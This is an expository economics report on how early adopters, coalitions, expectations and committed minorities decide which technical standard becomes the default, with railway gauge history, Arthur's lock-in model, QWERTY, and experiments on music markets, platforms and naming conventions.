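# How Early Coalitions Shape Which Technical Standard Becomes the Default

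## What a default standard is and how one comes to be chosen

A technical standard is a shared specification that people build products, tests or practices to meet, such as the thread of a screw or the format of a video disc. Often several specifications would do the same job, and one becomes the default standard, which new adopters follow unless they have a reason not to. Economists have argued since the 1980s about how much the default depends on early events (who adopted first, and who joined them) and how much on the merits of the option.

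Railway gauge, the distance between the inside faces of a pair of rails, is a familiar example. George Stephenson built the Liverpool and Manchester Railway between 1826 and 1830. He used the 4-foot-8-inch gauge of the mining lines near Newcastle where he had first worked on locomotives, plus half an inch to give the wheels more room. North American engineers visited his railway, took it to be the best practice of the day, and went home to build at that gauge or something near it. Later lines matched their neighbours. The economic historian Douglas Puffert (2000), in *The Standardization of Track Gauge on North American Railways, 1830-1890*, found only a handful of exceptions before 1870. By the 1860s the eastern half of the continent had nine regions with their own prevailing gauges, and from an average point on the network a train could reach less than a fifth of the track before the gauge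 changed. As long-distance traffic grew, the regions converted to 4 feet 8½ inches or close to it. The South converted last, moving more than 13,000 miles of track to the new gauge on 31 May and 1 June 1886.

Standards bodies formally define a standard more narrowly, as a document that a recognised body has approved, after consensus, for common and repeated use. ISO/IEC's *Standardization and related activities* (2004) sets out this definition, and national bodies such as Croatia's HZN repeat it. By this definition, North America had no standard gauge until the late 1890s, when the American Railway Association affirmed 4 feet 8½ inches in a non-binding resolution, although nearly all the track was already at or close to that width. A specification can therefore be the default for decades before a standards body approves it, and many approved documents never become defaults.

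### Three routes to a default

Railway gauges were mostly settled by competition in the market. Private companies chose their gauges separately, and regional defaults grew out of those choices. In many other contests, each option has a sponsor, a firm or body that owns or promotes it and invests in its adoption. VHS against Betamax is the best-known example. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) describes the usual tactics. Sponsors attract early adopters with low prices and promotions, and they try to influence expectations about which option will win, because a widely held expectation can be self-fulfilling. Buyers who fear choosing the losing option may wait.

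A second route is agreement in a committee or consortium. At ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, experts draft a text in a working group, national committees decide their positions on it, and all the member countries vote. A consortium is usually smaller and faster. According to ISO's *International standards and "private standards"* (2010), the first consortia in computing were often closed groups of firms that wanted to beat a rival approach, but some of their specifications still became defaults. Rival consortia can prevent a common standard, though van Wegberg (2003) argues that they also reduce the delays within any single committee.

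Most of these bodies cannot compel anyone to adopt a standard, so they rely on persuasion and on each firm's wish to be compatible with the rest. Their endorsement does seem to have some influence. Farrell and Simcoe cite a study of patents disclosed to standards bodies, which found that later patents cited a technology more often after a body had endorsed it, though a citation does not show that the technology was adopted.

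The last way a standard can become the default is by law. ISO distinguishes voluntary standards from technical regulations, which are legally binding, but a regulation can incorporate the text of a voluntary standard and make it mandatory for everyone the regulation covers. Legislators have also chosen standards directly, with mixed success. In 1851 Canadian legislators imposed a track gauge of 5 feet 6 inches on the Great Western Railway of Ontario, which had planned to match its American partners at 4 feet 8½ inches. By 1866 the company had laid a third rail at the American gauge, and two American railways had paid a substantial share of the cost. In Britain, Parliament restricted the spread of the 7-foot gauge that Isambard Kingdom Brunel had chosen for a different Great Western Railway, west of London. That company still ran trains on it until May 1892, when workers converted the last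 stretch over a weekend, according to Network Rail's *Why the end of the gauge war didn't standardise Britain's railway* (2021).

Farrell and Simcoe classify the ways a standard is chosen a little differently. They group governments with dominant firms and very large customers, since any of these may be able to impose a choice, and they add converters, which let adopters put off choosing. The third rail was a converter of sorts, as were the hoists some railways used to lift a car off one set of wheels and onto another.

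Real cases mix the routes. President Lincoln originally chose a 5-foot gauge for the first American transcontinental railway, but a group of Midwestern railways and their Eastern allies, already committed to 4 feet 8½ inches, lobbied Congress, which wrote their gauge into law. In the late 1990s, the choice of a modem standard moved from the market to a committee. Simcoe and Watson (2019), in *Forking, Fragmentation, and Splintering*, describe how US Robotics brought out a fast modem on its own specification, X2, in early 1997, while Rockwell, Motorola and Lucent backed an incompatible one called Flex. By October just over half of internet providers had upgraded to one or the other, but none of the big ones had. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations body, then got both camps to agree on a compromise in February 1998, well ahead of its two-year forecast, and sales picked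 up after the formal approval that September.

US Robotics seems to have been ahead in the market, yet it quickly endorsed the compromise. Simcoe and Watson pass on the explanation that the firm never expected X2 to win outright. Its early lead gave it bargaining power, and its rivals agreed to include much of its patented technology in the common standard.

### Why adopters follow one another

A product or standard has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people adopt it. A telephone, for example, becomes more useful with each new subscriber because there is one more person to call. The effect can also work through other firms. Developers write games for a console that many people own, and those games attract more buyers to the console. Such a developer is a complementor, a firm whose products make someone else's standard more useful. A film studio is also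 a complementor when its films make a disc format more useful.

A standard's installed base is the users and equipment already committed to it. For a railway, that meant its track, locomotives and cars. A railway that changed gauge had to pay a switching cost, which varied widely. The Ohio and Mississippi Railroad spent an estimated $1,066 a mile on its track in 1871, plus $5,060 for each locomotive, whereas the lightly built Southern lines converted in 1885 and 1886 for about $150 a mile, equipment included.

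Lock-in is the state in which adopters keep a standard because switching alone would leave them worse off. Spain and the Netherlands both chose broad gauges in the early decades of railways and came to regret it. The Dutch converted in the 1850s, when neighbouring Prussia showed interest in a through connection. Spain had little traffic with the rest of Europe until its network had grown large, so it had more track to convert than the Dutch by the time its gauge became a problem. Puffert (2001), in *Path Dependence in Spatial Networks*, reports that an estimated conversion cost of $5 billion had kept the old gauge in place.

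The word "alone" in that definition matters, and a small model from Simcoe and Watson shows why. Each firm prefers its own technology and earns an amount *b* from using it. It earns a further amount *c* if every firm uses the same technology. Take three firms, with *b* equal to 1 and *c* equal to 3:

| What the firms do | What each firm earns |
|---|---|
| Each keeps its own technology | 1 |
| One firm switches to another's technology, the third does not | 0 for the firm that switched |
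| All three settle on one technology | 4 for the firm that prefers it, 3 for the others |

Economists call the lasting use of several incompatible standards splintering. In this model, everyone would do better by adopting one standard together, but nobody gains by moving first, so only coordinated action ends the splintering. The South's railways were in something like this position in 1885. Lines on the northern edge stood to gain most from converting, and those deep in the South much less. According to Simcoe and Watson, a cartel brought the reluctant lines along by convincing them that all their neighbours would change too.

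The South had already begun to tip before that joint decision. A market tips when adoption of one option starts to grow without further persuasion. The Illinois Central converted its 548-mile line to New Orleans in 1881, which led a connecting railway to follow in 1882. A longtime traffic partner converted in 1885. Each conversion made the old gauge less useful to the railways that still used it. In a survey of the theory, Farrell and Klemperer describe competition between incompatible networks as unstable at first and sensitive to chance events, until it tips to a single winner and newcomers find it hard to enter.

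Simcoe and Watson observe that complete tipping is rare in practice, although they know of no systematic count. For example, two incompatible cellular phone technologies, CDMA and TDMA, competed, and each kept a significant share of the world market.

### Compatibility standards and safety standards

This report concerns compatibility standards, which let products work together, so each user gains when others adopt the same one. Most adopters benefit from being compatible, and a railway that laid an unusual gauge lost traffic because of it. But some firms prefer to remain incompatible. AOL had the largest instant-messaging network of the late 1990s and blocked smaller services that tried to connect to it, because it did not want to share the advantage of its installed base.

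A safety standard sets a minimum level of care, testing or performance, and usually costs its adopter something. Farrell and Simcoe report that roughly 43 percent of American National Standards are compatibility standards, and that much of the rest concerns safety and performance measurement. If the other firms in an industry adopt an expensive safety test, a firm that skips it saves money, and its products still work just as well with everyone else's. Unless customers or regulators punish it, the firm can gain by not adopting the standard. This difference from compatibility standards will matter for agreements among AI developers, which concern safety.

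### Doctrines

A doctrine is a body of accepted principles that guides practice. Around 1869 some British engineers began to argue that the cost of building and running a railway is generally proportional to its gauge. American promoters eagerly adopted this idea, which Puffert calls a "doctrine". Many pamphlets spread it, as did the example of a 3-foot line in Colorado whose first section opened in 1871. Hundreds of narrow-gauge lines followed. The expected savings were unrealistic, and in 1883 two companies trying to form a narrow-gauge trunk line from Ohio to Texas failed financially. New construction fell sharply, but the track already laid took much longer to disappear, as one would expect of an installed base.

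A doctrine spreads in some ways like a standard. Someone sets a visible early example, advocates promote it, and newcomers copy what they take to be the best practice. Engineers who have built one way tend to keep doing so and to train others to do the same.

The main difference is that a standard must be copied much more exactly than a doctrine. An 1832 report by New York's railroad commissioners put the proper distance between the wheels at "about five feet". This was sound engineering doctrine, since a railway works well enough at any width close to that, but it was useless as a standard. Engineers who had visited England and were following much the same model introduced four gauges within a range of 3½ inches, and their successors spent decades undoing the result. A doctrine is also easier to abandon. Someone who stops believing in it can often drop it without waiting for others to do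 the same, unless, like the narrow-gauge companies, they have already built something based on it.

### Cause or selection

The South offers the best evidence from the railways, though not proof, that early coalitions decide the default. Most of its pioneering lines used a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches, and a single line out of Charleston used 5 feet. Charleston's merchants then organised a series of regional conventions to promote a route to the Mississippi. The separate companies along the route built to the Charleston gauge and reached Memphis in 1857, other cities connected to the line, and 5 feet became the default for the whole region. It probably would not have won there without the conventions, but they were promoting a route, and the gauge spread with it.

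Other episodes fit the story badly. The Erie Railroad had a 6-foot gauge and arranged alliances with several proposed railways to reach the Mississippi. All but one reneged. The exception, the Ohio and Mississippi, converted to 4 feet 8½ inches in 1871, when new bridges gave it better connections at that gauge. From 1848 to 1852, Ohio law made 4 feet 10 inches the state's standard gauge, and most of its early railways used it, but Puffert concludes that the law "reflected the situation rather than created it", since companies that wanted another gauge could have one. The influence of the narrow-gauge promoters is harder to judge. They met in 1872 and agreed on 3 feet, and more than 95 percent of American narrow-gauge lines used that gauge. But the pioneering line in Colorado already had it, and locomotive makers' standard models may account for some of its adoption.

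Allies choose sides partly by guessing who will win. A large early coalition may therefore cause an option to succeed, or it may only be a sign that the option was already strong, and outside observers can't tell which. A clean test would be to give one option an early lead at random and see whether the lead lasted. Farrell and Simcoe say that natural experiments of this kind are difficult to find.

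Ohio's early railway gauge was chosen almost by chance. The promoters of the state's third railway reportedly bought a locomotive left over from a cancelled order because they liked its whistle. It was built for a gauge of 4 feet 10 inches, so they laid their track to fit. Their line became the nucleus of the state's network, and the gauge spread with it into Indiana and along Lake Erie to Buffalo. By 1880 only two short lines still used it. A chance early lead had set a regional default for a generation, then given way to a larger neighbouring network that had itself grown from Stephenson's half-accidental choice. This is only one case, and it began without a coalition. When there is an early coalition, does it cause the outcome, or do allies join the option that would have won anyway?

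## Why early adoptions can outweigh later ones

An early coalition can cause a standard to win only if its members' adoptions affect the outcome more than the same number of later adoptions would. The economist Brian Arthur showed how this can happen in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Four leading journals rejected the paper over six years, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Increasing Returns*.

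### Arthur's model

Arthur had already set out the model in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). Two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Adopters arrive one at a time, as their old machines wear out, and each must choose A or B on arrival and then keep it. Half are R-adopters, who naturally prefer A, and half are S-adopters, who naturally prefer B.

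An adopter's payoff is a starting value plus a fixed amount for every earlier adoption of the same technology. If *n*<sub>A</sub> and *n*<sub>B</sub> are the numbers of earlier adoptions, an R-adopter gets *a*<sub>R</sub> + *r n*<sub>A</sub> from choosing A and *b*<sub>R</sub> + *r n*<sub>B</sub> from choosing B. The payoffs for S-adopters have the same form, with *s* in place of *r*. When *r* and *s* are positive, the technologies have increasing returns to adoption. This can happen because of network effects or because engineers improve a technology as they gain experience with it.

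The next adopter's choice depends only on their type and on A's lead, *n*<sub>A</sub> − *n*<sub>B</sub>. While the lead is small, everyone follows their natural preference, so the lead follows a random walk, going up or down by one with equal probability. But if A gets far enough ahead, S-adopters start to choose it too. Every later arrival then chooses A, which increases its lead. The same can happen in B's favour. The two leads at which this happens are called absorbing barriers, because the walk stops being random once it reaches either of them. It is certain to reach one eventually, so one technology takes over the market.

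Arthur imagines an observer who knows everything about the adopters and their payoffs except the order in which they arrive. This observer can predict that one technology will win, but not which one. An outcome is path dependent when it depends on the order of earlier events as well as on people's preferences and costs. With constant returns (*r* and *s* both zero), the order stops mattering in the long run, and each technology ends up with about half the market. The same is true of diminishing returns, where a technology becomes less attractive as it spreads. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive as the good dam sites run out.

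### A worked example

Suppose R-adopters value technology A at 10 and technology B at 8, and S-adopters value A at 8 and B at 10. Each earlier adoption of a technology adds 1 to its value, and an adopter who faces a tie chooses the technology they naturally prefer. If A leads by 2 adoptions, an S-adopter values the two equally and chooses B. If A leads by 3, the S-adopter chooses A, and so does every later adopter of either type.

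From any lead short of a barrier, the next adopter is equally likely to move the lead up or down. A's chance of winning at each lead must therefore be the average of its chances at the two neighbouring leads. It is 0 when A is 3 behind and 1 when A is 3 ahead, so it rises between them in equal steps of 1/6:

| A's lead | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's chance of winning | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 5/6 | 1 |

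Without a coalition, A starts level and wins half the time. A coalition that delivers the first two adopters gives A a lead of 2, which raises A's chance of winning to 5/6. The coalition can do this just by moving two R-adopters who would have chosen A anyway to the front of the queue.

The example also shows that an early coalition can affect the outcome and still get too much credit. On average, A wins five of six contests with the coalition and would have won three of the six without it, so the coalition accounts for only two of the five wins.

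If each adoption adds only 0.5, A needs a larger lead to outweigh an S-adopter's natural preference. The barrier moves out to 5, so the two barriers are now ten steps apart, and A's chance of winning with the same coalition falls to 7/10. By the standard formula for random walks, the market now takes an average of 21 more adopters to lock in, compared with 5 when each adoption adds 1. The thesis *Backing the Wrong Horse* reports a similar pattern in simulations, where stronger learning effects led to earlier lock-in and a higher chance that the worse technology won.

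A coalition can even make the less popular option more likely to win. Suppose 60 percent of arrivals are S-adopters, who prefer B, and each adoption again adds 1. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online appendix about simulation models, gives a formula for unequal groups. If *q* is the ratio of S-adopters to R-adopters, here 1.5, A's chance of winning from a lead of *x* is (1 − *q*<sup>*x*+3</sup>) / (1 − *q*<sup>6</sup>). That chance is about 23 percent from a level start and about 63 percent from a lead of 2.

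The same two adopters would have very little effect if they arrived late. Suppose B has locked the market with a lead of 3 and ten more adopters have followed, putting it 13 ahead. Two committed adopters of A would cut the lead to 11, and the next arrival would still choose B. Reopening the contest would take eleven committed adopters, and even then A would have only a 1/6 chance of winning. Arthur similarly argues that a small subsidy to the excluded technology does nothing, while a large enough one can swing the whole market to it.

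The model leaves out owners of A and B, who could cut prices or recruit allies. It also assumes that adopters consider only past choices, although Arthur notes that rational expectations about later adopters can make lock-in stronger. Finally, it treats adoption as permanent, which matters a great deal for coalitions. The Erie Railroad's allies promised to build to its gauge but mostly didn't, and in the model such a promise would add nothing to a technology's lead.

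### QWERTY and its critics

The best-known example of path dependence is the typewriter keyboard. In the early 1870s Christopher Sholes arranged the keys to stop the type bars from jamming, and Remington put his typewriter into production. Paul David argued in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) that the layout became locked in as touch typing spread. Typists learned the layout that most employers had, and employers bought the machines that most typists could use. As more people used QWERTY, training the next typist on it became cheaper. Making a typewriter with different keys was also much easier than retraining a typist, so rival manufacturers switched to the layout typists already knew.

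August Dvorak introduced a rival layout in the 1930s that supporters said was much faster. David cited wartime US Navy experiments suggesting that the cost of retraining typists on it would be recovered within ten days of full-time work. If that was right, employers were passing up a very good investment.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, replied that there was virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse. They found serious faults in the Navy study. The two groups of typists were not comparable. The study also measured the Dvorak group's improvement from the first day of training to the last, but measured the QWERTY group's from the average of the first four days to the average of the last four, which hid some of that group's improvement. A 1956 test by the US General Services Administration found QWERTY at least as efficient, according to Interesting Thing of the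 Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout*, and research over the next two decades found little or no advantage for Dvorak.

In 1995 Liebowitz and Margolis distinguished three degrees of path dependence. First-degree path dependence means that early events affected the outcome but left nobody worse off, as with the side of the road a country drives on. Second-degree path dependence means that people made a sensible choice given what they knew, later found that another would have been better, and can't now switch at a reasonable cost. Spain's broad railway gauge may be an example. Third-degree path dependence means that people ended up with a worse option even though they could have known it was worse and had a feasible, worthwhile way to avoid it.

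Only this last claim implies that the market failed, and Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that it is often true, because someone can usually make money by preventing the mistake. For example, the owner of a better standard can subsidise early adopters and recover the cost once the standard has spread. Arthur rules this out by assuming that nobody owns the technologies, so his model's predictions are most relevant to standards without a sponsor.

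But early adoptions can decide the default without making anyone worse off. In the worked example, A and B are equally good overall, and the coalition still shifts the odds considerably. QWERTY may be another example. *Separating Myth from Probability* (Kay, 2011) found strong support for the view that specific historical circumstances shaped the keyboard's development. Yet *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY* (Kay, 2013) concluded that QWERTY and its foreign variants, such as the French AZERTY, were highly efficient solutions to the problems of their settings.

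The keyboard market developed only once, so we can't tell from it how often another layout would have won. The same is true of video recorders, so economists have had to estimate the effect of an early lead from sales data. In an experiment, researchers can run the same contest many times.

### Two experiments

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts set up a website where participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Most of the 14,341 participants were recruited through a site for teenagers. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to a group that saw only the names of the songs and bands. They divided the others among eight separate worlds, where every song started with zero downloads and each person could also see how many earlier participants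 in the same world had downloaded each song.

The worlds had the same songs and the same kind of listeners, so lasting differences between them had to come from chance and from people influencing one another. The researchers measured a song's quality by its popularity in the group that saw no download counts. Better songs did better on average. The best rarely did badly and the worst rarely did very well, but almost any other result was possible. Popularity was more unequal in all eight worlds than in the group without counts. In a second version of the experiment, the site listed songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them over a grid, and success became both more unequal and harder to predict. Salganik and Watts (2009) got similar results with a very different pool of participants.

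An early lead did not protect the worse platform in an experiment by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan (2009). Their 80 participants played in groups of four for 15 periods, choosing between two platforms in each period. Only one platform, usually the worse one, was available for the first five periods. No group got stuck on the worse platform in any of the sixty contests. According to a summary from Hossain's university (HKUST, 2010), when the better platform arrived later and charged a higher fee, it had 90 percent of the market after four periods. When the worse platform arrived later, it attracted some users for two periods and then lost them.

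Leaving the inferior platform was risky. *Platform Selection in the Lab* (Heggedal and Helland, 2014) reproduces the payoffs. In one version, each player earned 7 points per period after fees if all four stayed on the inferior platform and 9 if all four used the better one. A player who switched alone earned 1. The players faced the same kind of problem as the Southern railways, but they solved it within a few periods even though they couldn't talk to each other.

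The economist Tyler Cowen, in *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (Marginal Revolution, 2009), took the result as a sign that the lock-in theory "probably should be laid to rest", except perhaps for languages. Tom Bozzo (2009) objected that the experiment didn't really have increasing returns in David's sense, so there was no reason to expect lock-in. He seems right, and this difference is probably the main reason the two experiments disagree. Hossain and Morgan's players chose again every period and their earlier choices didn't carry over, so after five periods as a monopoly, the inferior platform had no installed base and was worth the same as at the start. In the song experiment, each person took part only once, and every download stayed in the count for later visitors to see.

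The players could also see from a payoff table which platform was better, while the listeners had to find out which songs were good and could use the download counts as a clue to where to start. And four people can converge on a new platform much more easily than a large crowd of strangers who arrive at different times.

A company choosing a standard usually knows more about it than listeners in the song experiment knew about an unfamiliar song, but it can't choose again for free every few minutes. The experiment also lacked a true network effect, because a song doesn't sound better when strangers have downloaded it. It shows that early choices can influence later ones, but not how strongly they would do so when compatibility matters.

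Hossain and Morgan's result is also less robust than it first appeared. Heggedal and Helland repeated the experiment with 108 Norwegian students and got the same convergence on the better platform. They then raised the payoff a player gets for being on the inferior platform with both players of the other type while the player's direct competitor is elsewhere. In standard theory this shouldn't matter, because the competitor would do better to come back. But with the higher payoff, the better platform's share in one version of the game stayed below 30 percent over the last ten periods.

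These groups didn't lock in to the inferior platform either. In the final round of contests, 27 percent of players switched platforms from one period to the next, compared with 4 percent under the original payoffs. But a head start for the inferior platform did make players about 11 percentage points less likely to choose the better one. Under the original payoffs the estimate was 9 points, but the evidence for it was weaker.

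### When a head start fades

In the worked example, the coalition's two adoptions matter because each adoption adds to the technology's value, no matter how many came before it. Suppose instead that only the first two adoptions of each technology add value. An S-adopter then gets at most 10 from A and at least 10 from B, so S-adopters always choose B. The market never locks in, and the coalition's two adoptions become an insignificant fraction of the total. Arthur makes the general point that both technologies can survive if returns level off. If returns level off after five adoptions rather than two, A can still shut B out, but only if it gets its lead before B has three adopters.

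Cheap converters weaken a head start because they let users of one technology benefit from the other's users. Suppose a free converter gives B's users half the benefit that A's users get from each adoption of A, and vice versa. A's lead then counts half as much, as if each adoption added 0.5. The barrier moves to 5 and the coalition's chance falls to 7/10. With a perfect converter, everyone can follow their natural preference, and an early lead gives no advantage. The third rail on Ontario's Great Western worked roughly this way by letting American trains use a line that had started with a different gauge.

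Fast growth can weaken an early lead. In Arthur's model only the order of arrivals matters, not their speed. But in a fast-growing market, many people may choose at about the same time, before they can see what the others are doing. Suppose the coalition delivers its two adopters and then 100 more arrive at once. Each sees only A's lead of 2 and follows their natural preference. By chance, one side will usually end up several adopters ahead, which outweighs the coalition's contribution. If later adopters arrive one at a time again, A's overall chance of becoming the default is about 58 percent instead of 83. Growth can also come from outside the early adopters' area. Ohio's railway gauge had a secure regional lead, but its neighbours' network was larger.

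A small coalition can fail if the rival standard is better by a large enough margin. Suppose B is worth 5 more to everyone, so that R-adopters value it at 13 and S-adopters at 15. After two early adoptions of A, an R-adopter gets 12 from A and 13 from B. Everyone chooses B from then on. A coalition of four would give A a chance of winning, but A would need a coalition of eight to guarantee it.

This assumes that adopters can recognise the better option, and that its quality doesn't depend on how many people have already adopted it. Arthur uses the car engine to show how the second assumption can fail. Petrol seems to have gained its decisive lead in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than steam cars. Manufacturers such as Ransom Olds then switched to petrol. Arthur suggests that steam might have proved better with the same development,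 so petrol's later superiority may partly have resulted from its early lead.

Salganik and Watts tested a false head start in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008). They inverted the download counts in their music market so that the least popular songs appeared the most popular, then let 12,207 participants carry on from there. For most songs, the false popularity gradually became real. The very best songs eventually recovered, but a song's popularity was less closely tied to its appeal than it had been with true counts, and people downloaded less music overall.

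## How expectations turn a few commitments into a majority

The adopters in Arthur's model look only at what earlier adopters have done. A firm choosing a standard usually must also look ahead, because it will use the standard for years and most of the other users may not have chosen yet. Suppose a new machine lasts ten years, and standard A has 20 users today while B has none. If a buyer expects 100 firms to adopt B next year and nobody else to adopt A, then B offers the larger network for nine of the ten years. A believable promise from those 100 firms could persuade the buyer to choose B before anyone has sold a B machine.

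*Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) models buyers who form expectations about the size of each network before they buy. In equilibrium those expectations must be correct, but more than one outcome can meet this condition. If buyers expect a firm to have a large network, they will pay more for its product, so it sells more and its network does become large. The same firm sells nothing if buyers expect nobody to buy from it. A coalition that changes what buyers expect can therefore change the outcome, even if its members buy very little themselves.

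### The bandwagon model

Expectations can also keep an industry on an old standard that everyone would like to leave. In 1985, the economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner worked out when this happens. In their bandwagon model, each firm starts with the old standard and decides whether to switch to a new one. Firms can see who has already switched, cannot switch back, and gain when others make the same choice.

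Suppose three firms decide in turn, each knows what the others want, and all would prefer a joint switch. If firms 1 and 2 have switched, firm 3 does best by joining them. Firm 2 can work this out, so it will switch if firm 1 does. Firm 1 can work out both steps, so it switches and the others follow. The same reasoning holds for any number of firms. In Simcoe and Watson's model of splintering, no firm gains by switching alone, but a firm can expect others to join it soon if they can see it switch and have reason to follow.

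This may help explain why the players in Hossain and Morgan's experiment left the inferior platform so quickly. They all had the payoff table, so each could see that the others would gain from moving too.

Firms usually know less than this about one another. The table below gives made-up payoffs for two firms, each of which knows only its own type. A firm gains 3 whenever the other uses the same standard, and a firm left alone on the old standard earns 1.

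| Type of firm | Both keep the old standard | Both switch | It switches alone | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 4 | 8 | 5 | Switches in any case |
| Willing | 4 | 5 | 2 | Follows, but goes first only if confident |
| Reluctant | 4 | 3 | 0 | Follows, but never goes first |
| Opposed | 4 | 0 | −3 | Never switches |

An eager firm starts the bandwagon. A willing firm also prefers the new standard, but it earns only 2 if it goes first and the other firm doesn't follow. If *p* is the chance that the other will follow, going first earns 2 + 3*p* on average, which is more than 4 only if *p* is above two-thirds. Two willing firms that each put the chance at one-half will both keep the old standard and earn 4 each, although each would have earned 5 if both had switched. Farrell and Saloner call this excess inertia.

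Talking can solve the problem for two willing firms, since neither has a reason to hide its preference. An opposed firm has no reason to pretend to be willing, because the firm it misled would switch and leave it alone on the old standard. But a reluctant firm would follow if the other switched and earns more if neither does, so it will claim to be opposed. A willing firm that might have risked switching may then stay with the old standard. Farrell and Saloner similarly found that communication removes inertia when firms want the same thing but can make it worse when they don't.

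This process depends on each firm gaining when others switch, which is often not the case with a safety standard. An early commitment to a safety standard may therefore not lead other firms to follow unless customers or regulators reward those that join.

### Announcements and early prices

*Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) considers a market that already has users on the old standard. New buyers arrive gradually, so those who choose the new standard early must use it while few others do. They bear a disproportionate share of the burden of the transition, which can make the market too slow to switch, a problem called excess inertia. New buyers may also adopt the new standard too readily, called excess momentum, because they don't bear the losses of existing users, whose network stops growing.

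A preannouncement (telling buyers about a product before it is ready) can decide which standard wins. Suppose one buyer arrives each month. The old standard has ten users, and buyers will choose a new one only while the old one has no more than 12. The new product will be ready in four months. If its sponsor says nothing, the next four buyers choose the old standard, which then has 14 users, so later buyers won't choose the new product. If the sponsor announces it now and those four buyers wait, the old standard still has ten users and the new one starts with four.

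The old standard's sponsor can respond with a temporary discount. If three buyers take the discount instead of waiting, the old standard has 13 users, and its sponsor can raise the price again without losing the market. Farrell and Saloner showed that a temporary price cut can keep a rival out permanently. They also found that such tactics have an ambiguous effect on overall welfare. In the example, the announcement helps the four buyers who waited but harms the ten who already own the old product. A sponsor has the same reason to announce a product that is years away as one that is nearly ready.

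Katz and Shapiro (1986) showed in *Technology Adoption in the Presence of Network Externalities* that low prices for early adopters can also decide which standard wins. Suppose ten buyers choose this year and forty choose next year, and buyers in the same year choose together. Standard B is worth 2 more to each buyer than standard A, and each existing user of a standard adds 0.3 to its value. Both cost the same to make. Anyone may make B, so competition keeps its price at cost, but only A's sponsor can sell A.

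If the sponsor sells A this year for slightly more than 2 below cost, it wins all ten early buyers and loses a little over 20. Those ten users make A worth 3 more to each of next year's buyers, which outweighs B's natural advantage by 1. The sponsor can then charge those buyers almost 1 above cost and earn almost 40. The worse standard wins, and next year's buyers are each about 3 worse off than if everyone had chosen B.

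Liebowitz and Margolis suggested that the better standard's owner could subsidise it. That would work here if B had an owner, since B could earn much more from next year's buyers than A could. But no maker of B will subsidise it when other makers can undercut its price next year. Katz and Shapiro also concluded, more generally, that a sponsored technology may beat a better one that has no sponsor. They found that when both have sponsors, the technology that will be better later has the advantage.

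### Which allies matter

Who adopts early can matter, as well as how many do. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) how much can depend on a single person. He defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. In a riot, for example, the instigators have a threshold of zero, and more cautious people join only once many others have.

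Imagine a crowd of 100 people who might riot. Each person's threshold is the number of others who must riot before they will, and the thresholds run 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts alone, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, nobody would join the first rioter, even though the average threshold would rise only from 49.5 to 49.51. An outside observer would probably call the first crowd violent and the second peaceful, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

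The same arithmetic applies to a sponsor looking for allies. Suppose 100 firms are considering a standard. One firm has each threshold from 0 to 9, two have a threshold of 11, and one has each threshold from 12 to 99. No firm has a threshold of 10, so ten firms adopt the standard and then adoption stalls. A sponsor who signed up those ten firms in advance would gain nothing, because they were going to adopt it anyway. But if the sponsor signs up one of the other ninety, the total rises to 11 and everyone else follows.

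In practice a sponsor can't see anyone's threshold, and the easiest allies to recruit are often those who would have joined anyway. A long list of early members may therefore add less than one firm that was expected to stay out. Firms also differ in size, whereas everyone in these examples counts equally.

In Granovetter's model, the outcome's extreme sensitivity to one person also depends on people watching one another without talking. In the crowd where only one person acted, the two people with a threshold of 2 could have agreed to join together. Each would then have had two others acting alongside them, enough to meet their threshold, and the remaining 97 would have followed.

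### Committed minorities

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues tested how large a group has to be to overturn a convention that everyone already follows. They divided 194 people recruited online into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, participants met in random pairs and each typed a name for a face in a picture. If the names matched, both earned 10 cents. Otherwise both lost 10 cents, although nobody's total could fall below zero. Participants saw only their partner's answer and didn't know how large their group was.

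Each group soon settled on one name. Confederates of the researchers then started using a different name and never gave it up. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25 percent of the population, the new name failed to catch on, and an average of only 6 percent of the other participants were using it by the final round. In the other five, where confederates made up between 25 and 31 percent, most of the group adopted it (72 to 100 percent). One of these successful groups had just one more confederate than a group where the new name failed.

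The largest minority that failed was 21 percent and the smallest that succeeded was 25 percent, so the tipping point in this game was probably between the two. Centola and colleagues had predicted about 24 percent, using a model in which people choose the name they have seen most often in their last 12 interactions. They don't expect the figure to be universal. Estimates from earlier theoretical models were as low as 10 percent, and studies of women in corporate leadership had suggested 30 or even 40 percent. Scholars of international relations describe similar tipping points in the spread of norms among states.

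A minority of 25 percent looks surprisingly small compared with the late coalition in Arthur's model, which needed eleven committed adopters just to reopen the contest. In that model, every past adoption counts forever. In the naming game, people choose again each round and forget old experiences, so the established name's installed base constantly shrinks. Simulations in the *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018) fit this explanation. The required minority is a little over 10 percent when people remember only four interactions, and 40 percent when they remember 100. If people like the new name twice as much as the old one, a minority of less than 10 percent is enough.

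Unlike the confederates, a real company might give up before it reached the tipping point if it failed to connect with most of its customers for dozens of rounds. In a group of 24 with six confederates, 18 of a confederate's 23 possible partners, or 78 percent, are outside the minority. At the start, almost all meetings with them end in a mismatch. Scientific American's *The 25% Revolution* (2018) lists other obstacles outside the laboratory, including rival committed minorities and active resistance from people who disagree.

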